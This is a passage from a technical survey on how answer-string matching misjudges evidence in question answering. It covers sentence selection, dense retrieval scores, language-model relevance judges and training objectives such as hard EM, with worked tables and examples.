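Because the selector sees at most 35 sentences, it can't always find the answer string. The string occurs in that part of the article in 78.2% of WikiSuggest examples and 49.6% of WikiReading Long examples. In 2016 Choi and colleagues divided the number of correct selections by all the examples, so even the oracle could not score above those figures. In 2017 they counted only the examples in which the oracle had found the string. The two scores are related by

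score on examples with the string = score on all examples / share of examples with the string

For the best selector on each dataset, this gives 52.8 / 0.782 = 67.5% on WikiSuggest and 37.0 / 0.496 = 74.6% on WikiReading Long.

| Selector | WikiSuggest, all examples | WikiSuggest, string found | WikiReading Long, all examples | WikiReading Long, string found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first sentence | 33.3 | 42.6 | 15.5 | 31.3 |
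| Soft attention, bag of words | 39.0 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 70.1 |
| Pipeline, bag of words | 52.8 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 69.2 |
| Pipeline, chunks | 44.9 | 57.4 | 37.0 | 74.6 |
| Pipeline, convolutional | 48.7 | 62.3 | 35.1 | 70.7 |
| REINFORCE, bag of words | 52.6 | 67.3 | 35.8 | 72.2 |
| REINFORCE, chunks | 46.6 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| REINFORCE, convolutional | 50.5 | 64.6 | 36.8 | 74.2 |

Division reproduces the published scores, except for two that are off by less than a point, so the selectors' choices were almost certainly the same in both versions. But the best selector on WikiSuggest is nearly 16 points ahead of the best one on WikiReading Long over all examples, and 7 points behind it over the examples with the answer string.

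The reversal seems to have caused an error in the published paper. Choi and colleagues first say that the WikiSuggest score, 67.5%, is lower than the WikiReading Long score mostly because of noise. Later they also attribute "higher proxy performance" on WikiSuggest to noise, although the table beside these remarks shows WikiSuggest lower. They probably wrote the second remark with the 2016 figures in mind, in which WikiSuggest was higher, at 52.8% against 37.0%.

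Noise could raise or lower the score. If the first mention of the answer is an aside, a selector that finds the real evidence further down is marked wrong. But a selector that compares words will easily find the sentences from which Google's answer box took its wrong answers, and it gets credit for them. The bag-of-words selector, the simplest of the three, did best on WikiSuggest and worst, or nearly so, on WikiReading Long, which is consistent with this second effect. Scoring selection separately on the good and bad pairs would settle the question, but nobody has done that.

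The published version also describes the metric in two different ways. According to the text, any sentence that contains the answer string counts as correct, but according to the table caption, only the proxy gold sentence does. Always taking the first sentence scores the same under both rules, but other selectors could score much higher under the looser rule. The difference would matter most on WikiSuggest, where the answer string occurs about 14 times per article, compared with about twice on WikiReading Long.

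The first denominator shows how often a system ends up with a sentence that contains the answer string, and the second shows how well the selector does when such a sentence exists. Neither shows how often the sentence supports the answer.

### Selection gains and answer gains

If every sentence containing the answer string also contained the evidence for it, better sentence selection should lead to better answers. The table lists selection scores over all examples next to answer accuracies, all using the bag-of-words selector.

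| System | WikiSuggest, sentence | WikiSuggest, answer | WikiReading Long, sentence | WikiReading Long, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first sentence | 33.3 | 44.0 | 15.5 | 26.7 |
| Soft attention | 39.0 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Pipeline | 52.8 | 45.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| REINFORCE, one sentence | 52.6 | 45.4 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| REINFORCE, two sentences | not given | 45.8 | not given | 42.2 |
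| BASE, first 300 tokens | none | 46.7 | none | 40.1 |
| Oracle | 78.2 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 43.9 |

Using the sentence chosen by REINFORCE instead of the first sentence raised the selection score by about 20 points on both datasets. Answer accuracy rose by 13.4 points on WikiReading Long but by only 1.4 on WikiSuggest. Soft attention and REINFORCE had the same answer accuracy on WikiSuggest, although their selection scores were 13.6 points apart, and BASE, which doesn't select sentences, did better than both.

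The generator often fails to produce the right answer from a good sentence, but these failures can't explain why selection helped so much more on one dataset than the other, because they are about equally common on both. Asked for the mother of the magician David Blaine, the system gave most weight to the sentence that names Patrice Maureen White but answered "Maureen". For another question it produced "Princess *UNK* of *UNK*", with markers for words outside its vocabulary, where the answer key had "Princess Marie Louise of Bourbon-Parma". When Choi and colleagues sorted 50 errors from each dataset by cause, they attributed 15 on WikiSuggest and 13 on WikiReading Long to the generator.

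The scores also come from different data. Choi and colleagues measured selection on the development set, which has 10% of the examples, and answers on the test set, which has 20%. Even the smallest of these sets has almost 200,000 examples, so sampling error is only about a fifth of a point. Tuning on the development set could have raised the selection scores slightly, but not by close to 18 points.

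A third possibility is that the generator didn't need the evidence. On WikiSuggest, always taking the first sentence gave 44.0% correct answers, although that sentence contains the answer string in only 33.3% of examples. At least 10.7 points come from examples in which the generator produced an answer that wasn't in the sentence. Some questions nearly contain their answers, such as "lands end' brand", whose answer is "Lands' End". For others, such as the main religion of North Dakota, a common answer is a good guess. A better selector gains nothing on such questions because the system already gets them right. The corresponding minimum on WikiReading Long is about the same, at 11.2 points, so this doesn't explain the difference between the datasets either.

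The remaining possible explanation is the quality of the pairs. In the WikiSuggest audit only 54% of pairs were grounded, and the answer-string filter ensured that every bad pair had at least one sentence containing the answer string. Selecting such a sentence raises the selection score, but the answer score rises only if the generator then reproduces the answer in the key. WikiReading Long also has many unsupported answers, but about half of its examples don't contain the answer string, so they give the selector no credit. This is the most likely reason for the difference, though the experiments did not isolate it.

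### Errors and spurious answers

The hand-sorted errors come from REINFORCE with the bag-of-words selector and one sentence:

| Main cause of the error | WikiReading Long | WikiSuggest |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence in the document | 29 | 8 |
| Generator failed | 13 | 15 |
| Question or answer is bad | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong sentence selected | 8 | 3 |

Nearly half of the errors examined on WikiSuggest were in examples with a bad question or answer, compared with none on WikiReading Long, where Wikidata had supplied the answers. Choi and colleagues blamed the selector for only 3 of the 50 WikiSuggest errors. Since 54.6% of the system's answers were wrong, that is about 3% of all examples. By the proxy metric, the selector missed an answer string that was in the document in 78.2 − 52.6 = 25.6% of examples. On WikiReading Long the two figures are much closer, at about 10% and 14%. The comparison is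 rough because each error was assigned a single cause, and the selector's mistakes on bad question-answer pairs were probably attributed to the pair. Even so, most of the selection failures counted by the proxy metric on WikiSuggest did not lead to errors that a person would blame on selection.

For the question about dried red grapes, the metric gives credit for selecting a sentence that doesn't help answer the question. The selector put 90.8% of its weight on the sentence about dry red wines in the Burgundy article. This choice counts as correct because the sentence contains the answer in the key, even though that answer is wrong. The generator then answered "Chardonnay", which is neither the key's answer nor the correct one.

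When asked where Alexander Friedmann died, the selector gave 63.6% of its weight to the sentence about his death from typhoid and 3.4% to the one that says he lived in Saint Petersburg. This was a sensible choice, since a person looking for the place of death would also go to the first sentence. But only the second counts as correct under the proxy metric, because it contains the answer string. The system answered "Crimean Peninsula", which is wrong.

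The metric can also fail to credit a good selection. For the South African politician Anchen Dreyer, the system correctly gave the position "member of the National Assembly of South Africa", a phrase that the article does not contain. The system put 98.4% of its weight on the opening sentence, which calls her a Member of Parliament. This choice counts as a failure in the 2016 scores and is left out of the published scores.

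It is harder to determine how often the system also reproduced wrong answers. In 2016 Choi and colleagues wrote that on the noisy pairs their models "can frequently guess the answer correctly", and in the published version that the models "frequently guessed the spurious answer". Neither version gives a count, but the audit and the sorted errors allow an estimate. Bad pairs and missing evidence account for 32 of the 50 WikiSuggest errors, which is about 35% of all examples. If 46% of the examples are not grounded pairs, the system must have matched the key on the other 11%, a guess rate of about 24%. Its accuracy on the grounded pairs would then be about 64%, compared with 45.4% overall. Both inputs come from samples of 50, so the guess rate could be anything from zero to about a half.

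The oracle's 60.0% on WikiSuggest is higher than the share of grounded pairs, 54%. To reach 60.0%, a system that got every grounded pair right would still have to match the answer key on 13% of the rest, and one that got 80% of the grounded pairs right would have to match it on 37% of the rest. In a footnote to the first version, Choi and colleagues suggested that the oracle may be able to fit the noise in the data and so answer more spurious questions "correctly". This is plausible because the oracle picks its sentence by looking up the answer, so the generator only has to find a phrase of the right kind among at most 35 tokens. If the question asks for a year and the sentence contains only one, copying that year will match the key even if the sentence is about something else.

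The 6-point excess is weak evidence by itself because the audit was so small. In 20 of the 46 points that were not grounded, the answer was correct but the evidence was missing, so a system could score up to 74% without reproducing a wrong answer. The oracle does show that the generator makes much better use of sentences chosen with the answer key, so 60.0% is not a fair estimate of what a perfect selector would achieve. A perfect selector would often find no real evidence, because the article contains none for many of these questions.

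### Sentences that people have labelled

Other researchers had paid people to mark the sentences that answer a question. The oldest of the well-known sets came from the question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, in which a correct answer needed a supporting document. Wang, Smith and Mitamura (2007), in *What is the Jeopardy Model?*, explained why that was not strict enough. The answer to "When did James Dean die?" is 1955. One sentence in a news article reports that he was killed in a car collision that year, and another says that a film studio hired a technical adviser in 1955 for *East of Eden*, starring James Dean. A system that took 1955 from the second sentence would get full credit under TREC's rules, because the document as a whole supports the answer.

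Wang and colleagues therefore had people judge individual sentences. For each question, a program collected every sentence from the retrieved documents that shared at least one content word with the question, and the judges marked the sentences that gave the answer. Of the 230 questions from the 2004 track, Wang and colleagues removed 27 with no correct sentence and 19 with no incorrect one, leaving 84 for development and 100 for testing. Removing the 27 has the same effect as Choi and colleagues' published denominator, since a system never has to recognise that there is no evidence.

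They also labelled training sentences for 2,293 more questions automatically, counting a sentence as correct if it matched the answer pattern and shared at least three content words with the question. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct sentence ranks above every incorrect one. Adding the automatic labels to 100 hand-judged questions lowered their model's score on the hand-judged test questions from 0.603 to 0.566, and a rival method's from 0.435 to 0.283. They concluded that the noisy data hurt every method, though a simplified version of their model improved slightly on the test set, from 0.483 to 0.492. Automatic labels have since become less harmful. In *Reference-based Weak Supervision* (2021), selectors trained only on automatically labelled web data scored 1 to 4% lower than selectors trained on the original clean data.

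The main fault of the 2007 set is how its sentences were chosen for judging. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) pointed out in *WIKIQA* that a sentence sharing no words with the question could never be included. Their example is the question "How did Seminole war end?" A sentence about the Spanish Crown ceding the colony to the United States answers it without repeating any of the question's content words. Requiring shared words makes the task easier for systems that count them. On the 2007 set, plain word counting had a mean average precision of 0.592, compared with 0.559 for a convolutional network. On WikiQA, the network did much better than word counting, scoring 0.619 to 0.489.

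For WikiQA, Yang and colleagues took 3,047 questions from Bing search logs and paired each with the summary paragraph of a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on. Crowdworkers first decided whether the paragraph answered the question. If it did, they marked each sentence that answered it on its own, assuming the reader knew what the pronouns referred to. Three workers labelled every question, and where they disagreed, other workers checked the sentence and the majority decided. The proxy metric replaces this human judgment of whether a sentence is enough to answer the question.

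Workers found an answer sentence for only 1,242 of the questions. The other 59% stayed in the data so that researchers can test whether a system recognizes when none of the sentences answers the question. Yang and colleagues' best system got an F1 of only about 32% on this task. But the labels cover only the summary paragraph, so the rest of the article may well contain an answer to a question labeled as having none.

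Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi (2016), in *SelQA*, had crowdworkers write the questions as well. A worker read a section of a Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it and marked the sentence or sentences that answered it. This yielded 7,904 questions from 486 articles for $770. The writer knows exactly which sentence the question is about, so a spurious match is unlikely. The weaknesses come from the writing:

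- Writers borrow words from the sentence they are asking about. Jurczyk and colleagues had other workers paraphrase the questions, and all four of their systems then ranked the correct sentence lower. The best one's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, fell from 89.9% to 85.2%.
- Some questions make sense only beside the text. "How were the initial reviews?" is one, and it became "How were the initial reviews in Criminal Minds?" To find such cases, the researchers ran every question through a search engine and sent 1,338 back to workers because the right section was not among the top five results.

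The dataset also has a second part, built automatically to test whether a system notices that no sentence answers the question. For each question, a program searched all of Wikipedia and collected the sentences of the five highest-ranked sections, which no one labelled by hand. A sentence from another article that answers the question could therefore count as wrong. This is the opposite of a spurious match, and it penalises a system for finding good evidence that the question's writer had not seen.

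Human labels are imperfect too. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) found that TREC's assessors had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered a question, although comparisons between systems remained stable. The judgements were also hard to reuse, because different systems rarely return exactly the same string. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page offers a partial solution, answer patterns, which let a program accept any string that matches. This is still string matching, and it has the weakness that Wang and colleagues illustrated with James Dean.

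Researchers can now use language models to look for mistakes in such labels. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used GPT-4o to search the training data of MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages, for relevant passages that the labels had missed. For a question about when a professional ice hockey organisation was established, the passage marked as correct gave 1997, while the right year, 1917, was in a passage treated as irrelevant in the dataset. Many other queries were so general that several passages answered them equally well. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as accepting passages about other food magazines for a question about which of two named publications was a food magazine.

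## Retrieval scores that count any passage containing the answer

In open-domain question answering, a system must answer a question from a large collection of text without being told which document to read. A retriever picks out a few articles or passages, and a reader, usually a neural network, takes an answer from them. Researchers often score the retriever separately, usually with a proxy metric like the one for sentence selection, counting a question as a hit if any retrieved text contains a string from the answer key.

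### From whole articles to short passages

Chen and colleagues reported this score in 2017 for DrQA, their system for answering questions from Wikipedia. Its retriever compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in about 5 million articles, gives rare ones more weight, and returns five articles. When the system was given SQuAD's questions without their original paragraphs, at least one of the five articles contained an answer string for 77.8% of the questions. Yet the full system, with a reader trained on SQuAD, got only 27.1% of them right by exact match.

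Spurious hits may explain part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues gave the reader the correct article, it scored 49.4%. If every hit had been as useful as the correct article, the full system would have scored about 0.778 × 49.4% = 38.4%, 11 points more than it did. The other four articles could also have lowered the reader's score, so spurious hits may not account for all 11 points. But the WikiSuggest audit showed that spurious matches are common in whole articles.

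*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) splits Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Its retriever, DPR, uses one network to turn questions into vectors and another to do the same for passages. The networks are trained so that the dot product of a question vector and a passage vector is large when the passage is relevant to the question. DPR returns the k passages with the largest dot products. It can match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage, which BM25, the usual method of ranking by shared words, can't do.

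*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (DPR, 2020) defines top-k retrieval accuracy as the share of questions for which the top k retrieved passages contain a span that answers the question. But its reported scores count any passage that contains the answer string, whether or not it answers the question. On Natural Questions, DPR scored 78.4% for k = 20 and 85.4% for k = 100, against 59.1% and 73.7% for BM25. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) explicitly uses the looser rule, treating a passage as relevant if it contains the answer's tokens in sequence.

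The same string-matching rule also selected some of the training passages. TriviaQA, WebQuestions and a set of TREC questions came without usable passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues trained on the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer. On these sets, a retriever could learn to find passages that contain the answer string without answering the question, and then get credit for them in the test.

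### Hits by chance

Suppose that none of the retrieved passages answers the question, but each has a probability p of containing an answer string for some other reason. If the passages are independent of one another, the chance f of a false hit among k of them is

f = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per passage, p | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
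| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

A long, unusual name might belong in the top row and a short, common answer, such as a year, in the bottom row. Aliases raise p because a passage counts if it contains any of them. Ten aliases, each with a 0.1% chance of matching, move a question from the first row to about the second, and one very common alias can do the same.

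The independence assumption is too simple, because passages retrieved for one question resemble each other. Matches therefore cluster, which makes the chance of at least one match lower than the formula gives. But p is probably higher for retrieved passages than for random ones, because they are about the question's topic.

If a share s of the questions has a genuine hit, the reported score is s + (1 − s) × f, where f is the chance of at least one false hit among the k retrieved passages. With s at 70% and a 1% chance p of a false hit per passage, the score is 75.5% for k = 20 and 89.0% for k = 100, even if the extra 80 passages contain no new evidence. False hits also make retrievers look more alike. If f is the same for two retrievers, the gap between their scores is the real gap multiplied by 1 − f, so a real lead of 10 points would appear as 3.7 points at k = 100.

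Published scores converge as k grows, though partly because a weaker retriever often finds the evidence further down its list. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) compared DPR with a system that retrieves phrases. At k = 1, the phrase system scored 6.9 points higher on Natural Questions and 8.1 higher on TriviaQA, but the scores were similar at k = 20. The paper therefore added mean reciprocal rank and the share of the k passages that contain an answer. These measures separate the systems better, but they still count any passage with the right string.

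### Checking the evidence by hand

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, looked at 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of DPR's top three passages contained the answer string. They read the matching passages and found that in 30% of cases these gave no evidence for the answer. With only 20 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. It may also be higher for new questions, since DPR had probably trained on many of these 20.

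One question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the answer key lists Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage mentions that Mendeleev's work had been published, then reports that the English chemist John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups in 1864. A careful reader of that passage would answer "Newlands" and be marked wrong, while the retriever would get credit for finding the passage.

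Asai and colleagues call a passage evidentiality-positive if it contains the evidence for the answer, and evidentiality-negative if it doesn't, whether or not the answer string is there. They produced these labels automatically:

1. A trained generator, which reads several passages and writes an answer, received ten retrieved passages for a question. It answered ten times, with a different passage hidden each time.
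2. If the generator failed only when a certain passage was hidden, that passage became a positive example. If it succeeded only when the passage was hidden, the passage became a negative one.
3. A classifier learned from these examples and from the passages that annotators had marked in Natural Questions. It then labelled all the training passages, with the correct answer in view.

The second step misses evidence that occurs in two passages, because hiding one leaves the other in place. Still, when Asai and colleagues checked the finished labels for 50 questions, they agreed with 95% of the positive labels and 96% of the negative ones. They checked up to two positive and two negative passages per question, all containing the answer string.

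They then trained a new generator to predict each passage's label, this time without seeing the correct answer, while it learned to answer questions. On the development questions of Natural Questions, exact match was 46.9% without any labels, 47.3% with labels from string matching and 47.9% with the evidentiality labels. The evidentiality labels were much more accurate than string matching but raised the score by only 0.6 points more. One likely reason is that exact match also rewards a right answer taken from a passage that doesn't support it. Asai and colleagues write that their method helps more on harder questions, but in their own results the old generator scored higher on the hard part of TriviaQA, 37.1% to 36.0%.

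### Retrievers drawn to passages without evidence

A retriever can rank a passage highly for its topic, largely regardless of whether it contains the answer. In *Evidentiality-aware Retrieval for Overcoming Abstractiveness in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) took 1,382 test questions with marked passages and deleted the answer from a copy of each passage. DPR scored the original above the copy for only 65% to 81% of the questions, depending on the question word. They also had ChatGPT write near-copies that left out the key evidence. Top-k accuracy fell substantially when they added up to 20 of these per question to the collection.

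To fix this, they trained the retriever to rank such damaged passages below the originals but above unrelated text. Top-20 accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.8%. The exact-match score of a reader that used the 20 passages also rose 2 points, from 36.9% to 38.9%, so the retrieval gain probably didn't come only from spurious hits.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested which documents retrievers rank above those containing the answer. One pair of documents was for the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first names Ubisoft in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. The second repeats the game's title and adds that it received mixed reviews. Retrievers ranked the second kind of document higher, and even the best ones put the document with the answer first less than 10% of the time.

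The string score treats these failures correctly, because a document without the answer string is not a hit. It can't detect the bias that Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, describe. A retriever built on a language model may already expect a certain answer and look for passages that mention it. For each of eight retrievers, they measured how much more probable the underlying model found the expected answer than an alternative:

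x = log p(expected answer) − log p(alternative answer)

They then gave the retriever two sentences about the question's subject. One expressed the relation in the question but gave the alternative answer. The other contained the expected answer but expressed a different relation, so it did not address the question. For all eight retrievers, the second sentence did better as x increased, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.30. When both sentences expressed the right relation and differed only in their answers, the correlations with x were 0.21 to 0.52.

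These correlations are modest, and the test used only short template sentences about facts for which the model already favoured the expected answer. But when the expected answer matches the answer key, the bias leads the retriever to spurious matches, all of which the string score counts as successes. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as the underlying models learn more facts.

### Supporting passages that count as misses

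The string score also rejects good evidence. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) gives the example of a system that answers "14 million residents" when the answer key lists a city's population as "14 million people". A passage with the system's wording would also count as a miss. The problem is worse for questions that need several passages, because some of the necessary passages don't contain the answer.

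Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in long PDF documents such as financial reports, where the retriever has to find the right page. The answer string occurred on a supporting page for only 112 of their 208 questions (53.8%). A reader has to calculate some answers, such as a ratio, from two figures, so those answers may not appear on any page.

Marking one correct page per fact does not solve the problem, because a report can state the same fact on several pages. One question asks for the highest percentage of voters who noticed more mudslinging than usual. The dataset marks a chart on page 7 as correct, but page 34 gives the same 92%, and a retriever that returns page 34 gets no credit. Yuan and colleagues therefore scored four retrievers under four definitions of a hit: the dataset's own pages, those pages after correction of labelling errors,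 any page with the answer string, and any page or pages that establish every fact the answer needs. Two of the retrievers, BM25 and E5, use a page's text, while ColPali and ColQwen2 use its image.

| Retriever | k | Dataset's pages | Corrected pages | Answer string | Any supporting pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 32.2% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 42.3% |
| E5 | 1 | 33.2% | 38.0% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
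| ColPali | 1 | 49.0% | 56.3% | 39.9% | 60.1% |
| ColQwen2 | 1 | 50.0% | 60.1% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| BM25 | 5 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 53.8% | 72.1% |
| E5 | 5 | 64.9% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 75.0% |
| ColPali | 5 | 73.1% | 79.8% | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| ColQwen2 | 5 | 78.4% | 84.1% | 56.3% | 85.6% |

BM25 beats E5 at both values of k when retrieval is scored by whether the passages contain the answer string. When it is scored by whether the supporting pages are found, the two tie at k = 1 and E5 leads by 3 points at k = 5. The image-based retrievers also lose most of their advantage under string scoring. At k = 5, ColQwen2 leads BM25 by 13.5 points on supporting pages but by only 2.5 on answer strings.

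According to the page labels, at least 5 of ColQwen2's string hits must also be false. Its 56.3% is 117 questions, but only 112 questions have the string on a supporting page. The number of false hits is probably larger, since ColQwen2 is unlikely to have found all 112. However, the pages were labelled by Claude, a language model, and two human reviewers found supporting pages that it had missed, so a few of these hits could be genuine.

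### People and language models as judges

A reliable judge that reads the passages can correct both kinds of error. Yuan and colleagues tested several on a second dataset, in which each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images. For 30 questions, two people matched each fact to the candidates that established it, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). The table compares other methods with the matches that both people made. Precision is the share of a method's matches that the people also made, and recall is the share of the people's matches that the method found.

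| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| String match on numbers and quoted phrases | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Claude, following a written protocol | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Nearly four in five string matches were spurious. The two small open models did much better, but neither met the standard Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, and the models agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.67).

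The choice of judge also affected a ranking of systems by the evidence they cite. Among 65 strong systems, giving credit for repeated evidence reversed the order of 11.4% of all pairs when Claude supplied the labels, 8.6% with InternVL3, 5.7% with string matching, and 2.9% with Qwen.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used a language model to check string matches in *NanoKnow*. They searched 97 million web documents with BM25 and took the top 100 for each question in Natural Questions. At least one document contained the answer string for 73.9% of the questions. They then had Qwen3-8B check whether the text around the match, up to 256 words on each side, answered the question, which reduced the share to 66.2%. The share for SQuAD fell from 78.9% to 70.9%. One rejected match was for a question about who won the previous year's women's college basketball title. The answer was South Carolina, but the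 document mentioned another team's loss to South Carolina in October.

By this check, about one string match in ten was false, compared with the 30% that Asai and colleagues found. With 100 documents instead of three, a question with a false match is more likely to have a genuine one too. About 23% of the questions without a confirmed document still had a string match, which corresponds to p of about 0.26% per document in the formula for chance matches.

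The check may also have been too lenient. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that language-model judges most often erred by accepting irrelevant passages, which often contained the words of the query but no useful information. A retriever that matches words would return the same kind of passage, and the judge would often accept it. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random guessing on irrelevant documents. More capable models were stricter, and GPT-4.1-mini was so strict that it rejected many relevant documents.

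The judge's instructions also define what counts as a hit. In *The RAT* (2026), the judge sees only the question and the documents, and decides whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. In *Verbal-R3* (2026), it also sees a proposed answer and is told to reject documents that mention the answer without the facts to support it. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the reference answers and emphasized not rejecting useful passages. A retriever could get quite different scores under these three rules, even with the same judge.

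A judge's mistakes accumulate as k grows, just as chance string matches do. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each spurious match, independently of the others, it will accept at least one out of ten about 40% of the time.

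## Training methods that cope with spurious matches

Distant supervision does not identify which part of a document supports the answer. If the answer string occurs five times, the training objective must specify how to treat those five matches. The objectives that researchers have tried differ mainly in how many of the matches they treat as correct.

### Four objectives on one question

Clark and Gardner (2018), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, give the example "Which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885?" The answer is Gordon, and the first three sentences of the passage each name him once. Only the second, in which rebels break into the city and kill him, answers the question. In the first, he returns to the Sudan to evacuate Egyptian forces, and in the third, the public acclaims "Gordon of Khartoum" as a saint.

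Suppose that partway through training, a model gives the three matches probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and spreads the other 0.40 over other strings in the passage. These numbers are invented. Training tries to reduce a loss, and four common losses are:

- first match: −log p₁
- every match: −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃) / 3
- maximum marginal likelihood (MML): −log (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)
- hard expectation-maximisation (hard EM): −log max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

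Each loss function determines how much credit a match gets. In a model that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, a training step changes each match's score in proportion to its share of the credit minus its current probability.

| Objective | Loss | Push on match 1 | Push on match 2 (the real support) | Push on match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 2.30 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
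| Every match | 1.71 | +0.23 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| MML | 0.51 | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| Hard EM | 1.20 | −0.10 | +0.70 | −0.20 |

Training on the first match, as Joshi and colleagues did, teaches the model to select the wrong span whenever that match is spurious. Training on every match pushes the matches towards equal probability. If a passage has three matches and the model already gives the highest probability to the one that supports the answer, each is pushed towards one third, so the supporting match gains least.

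MML favours the second match only because the model already did. Its loss reaches zero once the three probabilities add up to 1, however the model divides them, so a model that puts all its probability on the nickname learns nothing more from this question.

In this example, hard EM raises the probability of the second match the most. But if the model had started with a probability of 0.30 on the first match and 0.10 on the second, hard EM would have trained on the first, and each step would have made the model more likely to choose it again.

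Both MML and hard EM can only correct for spurious matches by learning from other questions. This can work because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, and sentences that answer "who was killed" questions tend to contain similar words, while the text around spurious matches varies. The correction fails if the spurious matches also follow a pattern, such as an early position or a date after "when".

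### Hard EM in practice

*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a model that first favoured a spurious calculation and later the right one. The example comes from DROP, a dataset whose questions require arithmetic on the numbers in a passage. The question asks how many sports at an event were not Olympic sports but featured in the Asian Games, and the answer is 10. The right calculation is 34 − 24, but the passage also contains "eight" and "two", which add up to 10. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with hard EM gave "eight + two" a higher probability than 34 − 24, but from 2,000 steps on it gave 34 − 24 the higher probability. With MML, this change happened only at 16,000 steps.

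The comparison of objectives covered several datasets and used BERT on each. In NarrativeQA, people wrote questions and answers about summaries of stories. In the open versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the system has to find its own passages in Wikipedia.

| Test data | Metric | First match | MML | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | F1 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| TriviaQA, open | Exact match | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
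| Natural Questions, open | Exact match | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| NarrativeQA | ROUGE-L | 57.4 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| DROP, numeric answers (development set) | Exact match | 42.9 | 39.7 | 52.8 |

The Wikipedia part of TriviaQA is noisy, so the gain of about 2 points there could partly come from fitting the noise better. That can't explain the gains on Natural Questions, NarrativeQA and DROP, where people wrote or marked the answers after reading a text. First-match training did surprisingly well, and Min and colleagues suggest this is because answers tend to come early in a paragraph.

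Min and colleagues also tested the effect of noise directly on NarrativeQA. The program normally matches the spans that overlap most with the written answer, which gives an average of 4.3 matches per question. When the researchers loosened this rule to give 7.1, the score fell from 56.1 to 51.1 with MML but only from 58.8 to 58.0 with hard EM.

A model can reach the right answer through the wrong span or calculation. In samples of 50 development questions per dataset, 98% of hard EM's right answers on NarrativeQA and 92% on DROP came from the right span or calculation. WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables, allows a larger check because it includes the correct database query for each question. Hard EM scored 83.9% on WikiSQL, against 70.5% for MML, and 88.5% of its right answers on the development set came from exactly the annotated query. These checks suggest that hard EM mostly learns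 the intended solution, although all three datasets have cleaner answers than TriviaQA.

To avoid locking in early mistakes, Min and colleagues mixed MML with hard EM during training. The published formula makes MML more frequent as training goes on, which would not help with early mistakes, so training probably shifts toward hard EM instead. In one test, hard EM alone scored 55.8, and mixing raised this to 58.1. The paper labels these figures as TriviaQA scores, but they match its NarrativeQA results, where MML also scored 55.8. On DROP, mixing made no consistent difference.

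### Pooling the mentions

The multi-mention model of Swayamdipta and colleagues doesn't have to choose a match at all. Three small networks score each mention of a candidate answer, using the question, the neighbouring words and the whole sentence. A fourth network adds up what the others found for all the mentions of the same string and scores the string itself:

- h(string) = f(the sum of g(h(mention)) over all its mentions)
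- loss = −Σₖ λₖ log(the sum of pₖ over all matches) − λ₄ log(the sum of p₄ over the strings in the key)

Here f and g are small networks, h is a vector that represents a mention or a string, k runs over the first three networks, and the λs are fixed weights that add up to 1. The first part of the loss is MML for each of these networks.

Pooling suits questions like the one about Lee Krasner's husband, where the evidence is spread over several mentions. But a string can gain support merely by recurring, and the answer string occurs almost 15 times in an average TriviaQA document. Still, the model does not always pick the most common name. When asked which villain three actors had played in *Doctor Who*, it chose Davros, although "Doctor Who" occurred more often.

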